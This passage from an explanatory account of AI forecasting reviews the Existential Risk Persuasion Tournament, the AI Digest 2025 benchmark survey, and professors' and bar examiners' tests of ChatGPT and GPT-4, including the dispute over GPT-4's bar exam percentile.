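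The experience changed Steinhardt's opinion of experts. In 2022 he thought that AI researchers underestimated progress even more than professional forecasters did. A year later he thought that at least some experts predicted better than those forecasters. His earlier impression came from hallway conversations, whereas the experts in 2023 gave exact probabilities and had a little money at stake. He added that experts who volunteer forecasts may be better at forecasting than those who don't. Any record of expert opinion therefore depends on how the opinions were collected, because a remark to a colleague and a considered forecast from the same person can differ a great deal.

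### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Some of the forecasts that Steinhardt compared came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a much larger project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. Its 59 questions covered nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise them. Finally, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate and revision. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

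According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, so the tournament's organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, accurate forecasts of nearer events and correct guesses about what other participants would say.

The experts were not representative of AI researchers. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted by Astral Codex Ten, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a small part of the tournament. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

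By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 forecasts. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what then happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
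| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the other group did. By the odds rule, each result is evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be very strong evidence if the outcomes were independent, but the same general advances in language models produced all of them.

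The experts' advantage did not extend to other subjects. Experts on climate technology also expected faster change than the superforecasters did, but this made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all 38 forecasts, the two groups were about equally accurate. On at least one measure of AI progress, superforecasters have since come to expect faster change than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while the median expert said 2030.

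The MATH question also shows forecasters revising their views after a result. The first round took place around July 2022, just after Minerva's score came out. The superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, barely above that score. By the final round they had raised their forecasts substantially. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest, where the forecast was 12.7% and the actual score was 50.3%, as a warning not to underestimate future progress. The AI experts had started with much higher forecasts, but perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva sooner.

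The superforecasters still did not raise their forecasts enough. In August 2023 Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed their revised 95th percentile, and a 15% chance that it would exceed the AI experts' 95th percentile. With a well-judged range, the chance would be 5%. Steinhardt attributes this to lack of practice, which leads people to underestimate how wide such a range needs to be.

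On average, individuals in both groups did no better than simple rules that predict no change or extend the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it was no more accurate than extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Extending the trend would have helped little with MATH in early June 2022, because the best published score had stayed at about 7% since the benchmark came out.

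### Accuracy on scores and beliefs about risk

The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster at about 0.4%. The organisers hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but accuracy on the 38 resolved forecasts had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that discussion did not materially change either group's views in four months, despite incentives for participants to share their best arguments. They say this would be puzzling if people weighed evidence by the rules of probability, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon show them to be wrong. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme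 forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future.

The two groups had also disagreed about much more than the speed of progress. Astral Codex Ten quotes the organisers' finding that the groups expected nearly the same 2030 scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. When the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across the board) would exist by 2070, their median estimate of AI-caused extinction rose only to 1%, so their low estimates did not come mainly from expecting progress to stall. McCluskey concluded from this that much of the disagreement was about whether rising scores show general intelligence or only skill at narrow tasks.

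The groups did disagree on some questions. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would judge that artificial general intelligence existed by 2030, while experts gave a 9% chance. The Institute followed up with a few participants in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, and most of them kept their forecasts.

If two people expect the same scores, seeing those scores gives neither of them a reason to move towards the other's view, however impressive the result, because the likelihood ratio between their views is 1.

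### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In late 2024, people were arguing about whether AI progress was slowing. AI Digest, a website about AI capabilities, ran a survey on what would happen in 2025. Its *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its mailing list, and all questions were optional.

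Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the respondents as mostly junior. Of the 73% who said they had professional or academic experience in AI, four-fifths had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The forecasts therefore reflect the beliefs of an enthusiastic and worried group, which may differ from those of the field as a whole.

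They forecast the best score on five benchmarks at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score given to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems; 1 matches a reference level that human experts set | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real problems in Python software projects | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
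| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two median forecasts were almost exact, one was seven points too high, and two were too low, by 13 and 20 points. These forecasters did not share the 2021 forecasters' strong bias towards predicting slow progress. Many respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained it.

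The largest error, on Cybench, arose partly because AI Digest had told respondents that the best score was 35%. It did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Some respondents also assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these might bring more scrutiny.

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, though forecasters reasoned sensibly that companies train hard for this benchmark and that scores climb quickly once they reach the middle of the range. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports a similar error in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that Lifland co-wrote. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%.

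Two results are less solid than they look in the table. The RE-Bench figure covers only five of the seven tasks. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its first and last scores come from rather different tests.

### Before and after o3

In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that it said had scored 24% on FrontierMath. The previous best score was 2%. o3's reported score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 made before the announcement. According to Epoch AI, that forecast was about 30 points below the eventual result, while the median forecast made after the announcement was about ten points above it.

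The later respondents had reason to raise their expectations sharply, but they seem to have raised them slightly too much, perhaps because they started from too high a figure. OpenAI had measured the 24% itself. Epoch AI, whose tests determined the survey's final result, later measured o3 at no more than 18.7%.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 people who forecast before the announcement and 275 different people who forecast after it, so the change between the two medians does not measure how far anyone changed their mind. The jump on FrontierMath was so large that o3 probably explains most of it, but smaller differences on other questions could reflect differences between the people who answered early and those who answered late.

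An unexpectedly high score on one benchmark can hide overestimates on others. Cotra answered the survey on 13 December, about a week before the o3 announcement. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had underestimated progress on FrontierMath but overestimated it on nearly every other benchmark. She still finished third in the survey's rankings.

### Why the same score can support different timelines

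Half of the respondents expected human-level machines by 2030, and the group predicted benchmark scores quite well. Respondents who expected such machines later were slightly more accurate on average, but the difference could easily be chance. The group's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the world is on track for human-level machines in 2030, although the AI Futures Project notes that a naive reading of the results would suggest this.

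Those who expected human-level AI sooner tended to forecast higher scores. Epoch AI argues, though, that a person can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still believe that human-level AI is decades away. It gives Lifland and Ege Erdil as examples. Lifland's median date for artificial general intelligence was around 2031, while Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has publicly argued that it will take several decades. A crucial difference between them is how much they think a rising benchmark score indicates progress towards AI that can do everything people do.

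RE-Bench tasks are well defined, give quick feedback and seldom require several pieces of work at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and goals that nobody has written down. Suppose two forecasters both expect a model to beat the human reference level on RE-Bench in 2025. One thinks the same methods will quickly overcome the remaining difficulties of real research, and the other thinks those difficulties are the main obstacle. A score of 1.13 would not change when either expects AI to do such research. To settle their disagreement, they would need to measure something on which their predictions differ, such as how much faster a research team works with AI.

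The respondents did worse on the rest of the survey, which covered some consequences outside the benchmarks. They expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a rate of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that even the faster growth rates people assumed would have led to only about $19 billion from the correct one. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

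Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The revenue figure is evidence against the second half of that remark, since customers seem to have found the models useful sooner than even an optimistic group expected. But revenue also depends on prices and marketing, so it is an imperfect measure of ability.

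Some forecasters have since changed the evidence they rely on. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, gives more weight to uplift, meaning how many times faster people write software with AI, than to any other evidence. It gives less weight to time horizon because it is easier to say how much uplift would correspond to fully automated coding. Time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. Uplift is harder to measure, so the forecasters are accepting weaker data on a question closer to the one they care about.

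AI Digest's 2026 round includes a question on uplift, as well as questions on benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. The round closed on 25 January 2026, but final scoring is still pending because Manifold's matching question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, resolves on data as of 31 December.

In a separate forecast published in January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon by December would be 24 hours at a 50% success rate, up from about five hours. In February the testing organisation METR, where she now works, estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The estimate behind this revision was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because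 METR had few tasks long enough to test the model.

She had also thought it about 80% likely that, at the end of 2026, AI would still be unable to write from scratch a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she wrote that she had decided this prediction had failed after AI proved a series of theorems, but found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed when she scored it.

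## Professors who gave language models their own exams

Forecasting contests usually rely on benchmarks that other people wrote, but a professor can test a model on their own exam, with questions that may never have been online, and compare its marks with those of real students. In early 2023, three professors gave such exams to OpenAI's models and published the models' answers and marks.

### Caplan's midterm and his bet

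Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, likes to bet against dramatic predictions. According to The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future*, he had won all 23 of his bets that had come due by April 2023.

Around the end of 2022, Caplan's colleague Alex Tabarrok told him that AI could already beat most of their economics students. Caplan tested this with his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics. It had six statements for students to call true or false and explain, worth ten points each, and two short-answer questions worth 20 each. An A started at 60. He predicted that ChatGPT would get a C-, the grade he gives students who repeat relevant slogans but show little comprehension. It scored 31, as he reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*. He took this as a sign that enthusiasts were picking out the best answers.

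The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought ChatGPT's D was remarkable compared with what earlier computers could do. He likened the model to a chess-playing horse that people call unimpressive because it wins only three games in ten. Caplan agreed that a D was impressive in some sense but couldn't get excited about it, because he was comparing ChatGPT with what his friends had told him about it.

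In *AI Bet!*, Caplan argued from a base rate, estimating that at least 95% of new technologies promise far too much and deliver too little. A reader replied that someone who always predicts failure will be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that matters. Another problem is that the 95% describes how often technologies disappoint people who expect them to change the world, and a program can pass an economics exam without changing the world.

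Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at Epoch AI, bet against Caplan. By 30 January 2029, Caplan would give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, allow it one attempt at each, and mark its answers as if a student had written them. Barnett would win if the AI got an A or A- on at least five. Barnett paid the $500 stake in advance. If he thought an exam or its marking was unfair, he could appeal to Tabarrok or another agreed economist, who could replace the exam with an older one.

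Caplan later wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B three years later, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam in 2029 had an independent 50% chance of an A, the AI would get As on at least five of six only about 11% of the time. If that is what Caplan expected, he thought he had roughly a 90% chance of winning.

### GPT-4's A

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Collin Gray, a reader of Caplan's blog, gave it the same midterm. Caplan scored its answers 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class (*GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*). Barnett also gave GPT-4 the exam, marked it himself in what he hoped was Caplan's style, and gave it 66 (*GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*).

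| Question (points) | ChatGPT, marked by Caplan | GPT-4, marked by Caplan | GPT-4, separate run, marked by Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cuts and demand for labour (10) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Krugman on productivity and jobs (10) | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Licences for car mechanics (10) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Landsburg on open borders (10) | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Credit markets and education (10) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| IQ and the return to college (10) | 3 | 8 | 10 |
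| Inflation and the minimum wage (20) | 6 | 17 | 8 |
| Immigration and productivity (20) | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| Total (100) | 31 | 73 | 66 |

One of GPT-4's full-mark answers was to a question about whether the economist Paul Krugman thinks job losses in an industry with rising productivity are a market failure that justifies regulation. He doesn't, because other industries take on workers and living standards rise overall. ChatGPT had got this wrong. GPT-4 answered that Krugman sees such losses as a natural result of technological progress that doesn't call for government intervention, and Caplan wrote that this was exactly what Krugman said. The mark was generous, since GPT-4 left out the new jobs in other industries, an omission Caplan had listed among ChatGPT's faults.

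GPT-4 did badly on the question about car mechanics. In the question, the government starts to license mechanics, the quality of their work does not improve, and students must say whether mechanics' wages will definitely rise. Caplan's answer is yes, because licences reduce the number of mechanics without reducing the demand for repairs. GPT-4 said no, arguing that customers might not pay more for the same quality. It failed to apply supply and demand, because customers bid up the price of repairs when there are fewer mechanics. In Barnett's run, GPT-4 added that an easy licence might not keep many mechanics out. One of Barnett's readers made the same point in objecting to the word "definitely", and the objection is fair.

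Caplan first thought that GPT-4's training data included his January blog post, which contained the answers. Friends who knew the field assured him that it did not. GPT-4's mistakes support their view, since the post gave "true" as the answer to the question about mechanics and GPT-4 answered "false" in both runs.

He then ran a better check, using the midterm for a new public policy course that had no earlier exams. On 3 April 2023, Caplan reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that the model had scored 74 out of 90, the highest in the class. He compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who would not believe in the resurrection until he had touched the wounds. By the odds rule, this result was much stronger evidence than the first A, because a model without the ability could not have got it by memorising Caplan's answers.

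The first question on the new exam was a calculation about a pandemic that will cost a population 1,000,000 life-years if nothing is done. Decisive action will cut the loss to 200,000 but lower everyone's quality of life by 1% for a year. The action stops being worthwhile above a population of 80 million, where the 1% loss exceeds the 800,000 life-years saved. GPT-4 got full marks. A reader who tried the question on Microsoft's Bing Chat got the right answer in only one of its three modes. Bing Chat had found Caplan's post online, so the reader wrote a simpler version with different numbers, and the mode that had succeeded could not solve it. Gray gave the simpler version to GPT-4, which solved it.

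### Whether Caplan conceded

When he reported the first A, Caplan wrote "When the answers change, I change my mind", but added that he was not conceding the bet because he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. He told The Guardian that he would probably lose. Aaronson wrote in April 2023 that only technicalities in the bet's terms had kept Caplan from formally conceding.

No formal concession seems to have followed. The terms require six exams, and nobody appears to have published a run of all six. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) grants that AI has developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but he does not mention the exams.

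There was a reason to wait in 2023. Even if GPT-4 had an 80% chance of an A on each exam, it would get A's on at least five of six only about two-thirds of the time, and Barnett was not yet sure that it could win. By late 2026 models are so much stronger that this is now a weak reason to wait.

Caplan trusted his exam both when ChatGPT failed it and when GPT-4 passed it. Managerial Econ's *How will AI change Education and Computer Science?* (2023) quotes him in May 2023 as saying that he was known for tough tests of deep understanding and that GPT-4 already got As on them.

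### Aaronson's quantum information final

Aaronson gave GPT-4 the 2019 final from his honours undergraduate course on quantum information at the University of Texas at Austin. As far as he could establish, the exam had never been online. In *GPT-4 gets a B on my quantum computing final exam!*, he reported a score of 69 out of 100, which he considered a B. The students had averaged 74.4, although many of the weaker ones had dropped the course by then. They had also just spent a term on problem sets and a practice final, while GPT-4 was given none of the course material.

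GPT-4 did best on the true-or-false and conceptual questions, which many students had found hardest. It got 17 of 20 true-or-false statements right. For one about the best possible result in a certain two-player game without quantum effects, GPT-4 correctly answered "true" but justified it with an unrelated theorem about copying quantum states. It still got the point, because Aaronson graded only the true-or-false answer, as he would for a student.

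GPT-4 was worse at calculation. One question asked for the smallest positive n for which 2^n leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 105. The answer is 12, since 2^12 = 4,096 = 39 × 105 + 1. GPT-4 correctly worked out that n had to divide 48 and began checking the possibilities, but it gave the remainder for 2^12 as 16 and answered 24. A calculator would have prevented the mistake. Aaronson had not connected GPT-4 to one, so the B probably underestimates what the model could have done with ordinary tools.

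### Landsburg's economics exam

Steven Landsburg teaches economics at the University of Rochester and wrote the passage on open borders in Caplan's midterm. In April 2023 he made an exam of nine questions from recent finals in his second-year course. He expected ChatGPT to get at least a few things right, but he reported in a post on his blog, The Big Questions' *ChatGPT fails economics* (2023), that it scored zero. A reader then gave the exam to GPT-4, which scored four out of 90. The Big Questions' *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023) gives all the answers, and Landsburg says in the comments that his students' median was around 75%.

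| Exam | What most questions ask | Marker | GPT-4's score | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, labour economics | Judge a claim and give the standard reasoning, or report an author's argument | Caplan | 73/100 | Three scored higher |
| Caplan, public policy | Apply or explain the course's arguments | Caplan | 74/90 | None scored higher |
| Aaronson, quantum information | Judge statements, calculate, design circuits | His head teaching assistant, then Aaronson | 69/100 | Mean 74.4 |
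| Landsburg, intermediate economics | Solve a puzzle in which the familiar answer is wrong | Landsburg | 4/90 | Median about 75% |

Landsburg's best-known question concerns two pieces of fruit that sell at the same price, one from a monopolist and one from a competitive industry. The buyer likes them equally and wants to conserve society's resources. A competitive price is close to the cost of production, while a monopolist's price includes a markup. If both sell for $1, the competitive fruit used almost a dollar's worth of resources and the monopolist's perhaps 80 cents' worth, so the buyer should choose the monopolist's. GPT-4 recommended the competitive fruit because competitive markets are efficient, a rule students learn in their first economics course, but that rule doesn't determine which fruit used fewer resources.

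The question about mechanics on Caplan's midterm was similar, and GPT-4 failed it too. So the two economists' results are less contradictory than their total scores make them look. In 2023 GPT-4 could reproduce well-known arguments but often went wrong when a familiar phrase pointed to the wrong conclusion. Caplan's exam had one or two such questions, and he gave partial credit. Landsburg's consisted almost entirely of them, and he gave no points for material that students should have known before the course. When GPT-4 correctly worked out an amusement park's profit without a fence, he called the calculation too elementary to earn points.

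An easier exam produced the opposite result. In *ChatGPT has Aced the Test of Understanding in College Economics*, Geerling, Mateer and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a standardised test for introductory courses. It ranked in the 91st percentile in microeconomics and the 99th in macroeconomics, compared with students who had just finished such a course.

Landsburg's exam had flaws. When he turned the exam's graphs into equations for the models, he left out two assumptions that the problems needed. In another question, the government gives free coffee to 100 people queueing for cheap raspberries. Each cup costs $1 and is worth 75 cents to the person who drinks it. GPT-4 put the social cost at $25. Landsburg's answer was $100, because the coffee makes queueing more attractive and people compete harder for places until the benefit disappears. Several readers disputed this, and he agreed that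 the cost would be $25 if nobody expected the coffee. These problems might justify a few extra points, but an answer in which a grocery monopoly sets its price equal to its cost is still wrong.

A better prompt helped more. One reader told GPT-4 to answer as Landsburg, to consider only this one purchase and to work step by step, and it chose the right fruit twice in a row. Landsburg suspected that it had found his blog post. The reader replied that it had no web access, and that the last two instructions alone explained the improvement. Landsburg was mildly impressed, but objected that a policymaker needs to know what is true, and a model that gives one answer as Landsburg and another as someone else is no help with that. The prompt also contained a hint, since it warned against the general rule that had misled the model. The reader had shown that GPT-4 could do the reasoning, but not that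 it would do so for someone who didn't already know the answer.

### Later runs of Landsburg's questions

In March 2024 Tabarrok asked Claude 3 Opus, then one of the strongest models, some of the questions. Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg’s Economics Exam* (2024) reports that the model also chose the fruit from the competitive industry and reached the right answer only after several rounds of leading questions.

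Landsburg used the fruit question again in the Wall Street Journal that August. In the passage that Marginal Revolution's *What aspiring economists aren't being taught* (2024) reprints, he says that the latest ChatGPT could not solve it. He adds that most of his second-year students could, but almost none of the lawyers, accountants, entrepreneurs and scientists he had tried it on. That weakens the question as a test of general intelligence, because if clever people without the training usually fail it, a model's failure mainly indicates that it lacks a habit economics courses teach.

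All these runs came before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. A reader later asked Landsburg to try such models, but he doesn't seem to have published a new result. His questions and answers have now been online for more than three years, so he would need new ones to test them.

A case at Brown University gives indirect evidence about newer models. In 2026 the economist Roberto Serrano set a closed-book, take-home midterm in advanced mathematical economics. According to Friedman, in *AI and Exams*, AI could do the problems and at least 50 students cheated. When Serrano moved the final into the classroom, about half of those with perfect midterm scores did not take it. FlowingData links to a chart showing that students' marks were much lower on the final than on the midterm. Nobody ran a controlled test, and the problems were probably not puzzles like Landsburg's,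 but many students evidently relied on AI for an exam well above the level of Caplan's.

### One marker and one attempt

Caplan admitted that he knew which answers came from a machine. But when he marked GPT-4, he stood to lose $500 if models kept getting As, so any bias from the bet would have lowered its score. Barnett, who stood to gain from the bet, gave GPT-4 a lower total than Caplan did. Both totals were As, so the grade probably did not depend on who marked it.

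Marks on single questions were much less reliable. Caplan gave 17 out of 20 to GPT-4's answer on the minimum wage, and Barnett gave eight to an answer from a different run. The two answers made similar points and contained the same error about demand. The one Barnett marked also had a doubtful passage on automation, but that hardly explains a nine-point difference. Aaronson's teaching assistant, who regularly marked real students' work, gave GPT-4 full credit for a calculation that was wrong from the first line. Readers caught the mistake, which they could do only because Aaronson had published every answer, and GPT-4's total fell from 73 to 69.

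GPT-4's answers also varied between attempts. It answered "false" to the question on credit markets in Caplan's run and got four points, but answered "true" in Barnett's and got ten. When Aaronson retried one circuit question with different instructions, GPT-4 gave an almost perfect explanation, but he kept the first attempt's score of one out of five. On a second run of Landsburg's exam, GPT-4 reversed its answer about whether oil companies were colluding.

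The exam format may have lowered the models' scores. One of Caplan's readers noted that a model that must write "true" or "false" first cannot reason before answering. ChatGPT's answer on credit markets supports this. It wrote "false" and then gave an explanation that, as Caplan remarked, logically led to "true".

Differences of this size can change a grade near a boundary, but they are too small to raise GPT-4's four points on Landsburg's exam to a pass, or to lower its 74 on Caplan's second exam, where an A started at 50, to a B.

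Other readers thought the comparison was unfair to the students, because a long, fairly easy exam with little time favours a machine, which always finishes. Caplan did not say how many students ran out of time, so it is hard to know how much this helped GPT-4.

### Caplan's own opinions

Many readers objected that Caplan's exams reward students for knowing what he thinks. Two questions on the second midterm explicitly ask for Caplan's views. Another asks whether someone who wants to do the most good with their money should fund a universal basic income or an experiment on one. Caplan took five points off GPT-4's answer, partly because it didn't say that the real purpose of an experiment would be to convince supporters that the policy is misguided. A commenter on Landsburg's blog called Caplan's exam a test of "guessing the teacher's password" and thought GPT-4 had learned the password from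 Caplan's many blog posts.

The objection is partly right, because GPT-4 had almost certainly trained on some of Caplan's writing. But students in his course also knew his views, and GPT-4 outscored all of them. It lost the most points where it did not share his opinions, and got full marks on the pandemic calculation, where his opinions did not matter. A reader of Caplan's blog, Bet On It, applied the objection to the first midterm by replacing GPT-4's marks on the Krugman and Landsburg questions with its average on the other true-or-false questions. This lowered the total from 73 to 63.5, still an A.

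### From exam marks to work

Readers of Bet On It also pointed out that Caplan's book *The Case Against Education* argues that degrees are valuable mostly as signals. On this theory, an employer can infer from a good grade that a graduate is clever and hard-working, even if the job never requires labour economics. That inference depends on abilities occurring together in people, and they may not occur together in the same way in a model. Caplan's theory is therefore a reason to infer less from GPT-4's A than from a student's.

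He did draw some wider conclusions from the A. It sharply raised his hopes that the next version of the image generator DALL-E could illustrate his graphic novel, although an economics exam is weak evidence of drawing ability. He told The Guardian that AI's economic effects would be much bigger, and come sooner, than he had expected. But he had expected so little that even ten times as much might not be huge. He also expected people to adopt AI slowly, as they had the telephone and electricity.

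In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan still doubts that AI will do anything dramatic soon. The exams gave him no reason to abandon that belief, since they measured what a model could answer and not how quickly firms would use it. *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of his second bet with Barnett. Barnett wins if, in any year before 2043, the world economy becomes more than 30% larger than its previous peak.

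## The bar exam and medical licensing questions

Licensing exams decide who may practise a profession, so when a model passes one, people think the result has implications for lawyers or doctors. OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and announced that it had passed a simulated American bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had scored around the bottom 10%. Newspapers and law professors repeated the claim widely. The finding that GPT-4 passed has held up well, but the top 10% figure has not.

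### Where the 90th percentile came from

Daniel Martin Katz, a law professor at Chicago-Kent College of Law, tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam in December 2022. According to *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), it trailed human test takers by about 17%. The law school's *Just the Beginning* recounts that Katz then thought it quite possible that a language model would pass that part within 18 months. GPT-4 passed it within about three months.

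The Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states share, has 200 multiple-choice questions and a written half of six essays and two practical tasks. Each half is worth 200 points. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, for a total of 298. Most of these states require 270 to pass. Katz, Bommarito and Gao, who ran the test with another colleague, put the total at about 297 and the average written answer at 4.2 out of 6. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* noted that the score exceeded even Arizona's high threshold of 273.

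Multiple-choice scores on the bar exam are scaled, meaning that examiners adjust the number of correct answers for the difficulty of each sitting. A score therefore keeps the same meaning from year to year, according to The Bar Examiner, a magazine for the people who run the exam. This allows GPT-4's 158 to be compared with the July 2026 average of 140.7, which TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* reports. A percentile also depends on the comparison group, because it is the share of that group who scored lower.

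The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, publishes no percentiles for it. OpenAI explained how it had calculated percentiles for other exams but not for this one. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, found a likely source for OpenAI's percentile in a footnote to an early draft by Katz's team, which mentioned a percentile chart available online. The best-known such charts come from Illinois, which until 2019 published percentiles for its own, similar exam. In its February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

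### Martínez's comparison groups

Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. On the Illinois charts, the median candidate scored the equivalent of about 264 in February and about 282 in July. Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, kept GPT-4's reported scores and changed only the group he compared it with.

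| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figures come from another Illinois chart. No chart existed for the last two groups, so Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve. He took the average for first-time takers, 287.6, from the examiners' data, and worked out the spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate:

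standard deviation = (pass mark − average) / z

Here z is the number of standard deviations between the average and the point below which the failing share of candidates lies. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is then 0.3 standard deviations above the average, higher than 62% of first-time takers. About 31% of first-time takers score below 270. Without them, 69 of every 100 remain, and GPT-4 beats 31 of those, or 45%. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which matches his figure for a score of 300.)

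OpenAI had called its percentiles conservative, but it had used the one of the four comparison groups that gave GPT-4 the highest percentile. According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez told a course for New York lawyers that first-time takers seemed the most accurate comparison, or people who passed if the percentile is meant to show how GPT-4 compares with an actual lawyer. Even comparing it with people who passed somewhat overstates the model's ability, because candidates gain nothing by scoring far above the pass mark.

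The 15th percentile for the written half is a rougher estimate than the other figures. Martínez calculated it by excluding everyone who scored below 135 on that half, which assumes that nobody passed with a lower written score. Strong multiple-choice answers can make up for weak essays, and he concedes that the assumption is implausible. Some lawyers must have passed with essays worse than GPT-4's, so its true rank among them is probably a little higher.

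GPT-4's score of 140 is also uncertain. Official graders use detailed guidelines for each question and first practise on 30 essays until their marks agree. Katz's team were lawyers, but they did not report using a rubric or having trained as bar examiners. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample "good" answers from Maryland, whose marks are unknown. When they first graded the essays, they knew which ones GPT-4 had written, though independent lawyers later graded blinded samples and gave the same marks or higher.

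Martínez calculates that if GPT-4's written score were nine points too high, its essays would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time takers. For GPT-4 to have failed, the score would have to be 28 points too high, which would put its essays at about the 4th percentile. He accepts that an error that large is unlikely and that GPT-4 passed.

He also reran the multiple-choice half 50 times and got 75.6% right, compared with the original 75.7%. Changing the prompt made a larger difference. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when the only instruction was "Please answer the following question" and 79.5% with worked examples and a detailed prompt. Among first-time takers, those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles, so the prompt changed GPT-4's rank almost as much as the choice of comparison group did.

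### Lawyers' reactions and later law exams

According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion. Both sides agree that GPT-4 passed, so their dispute matters mostly to people who had read "top 10%" as a comparison with lawyers.

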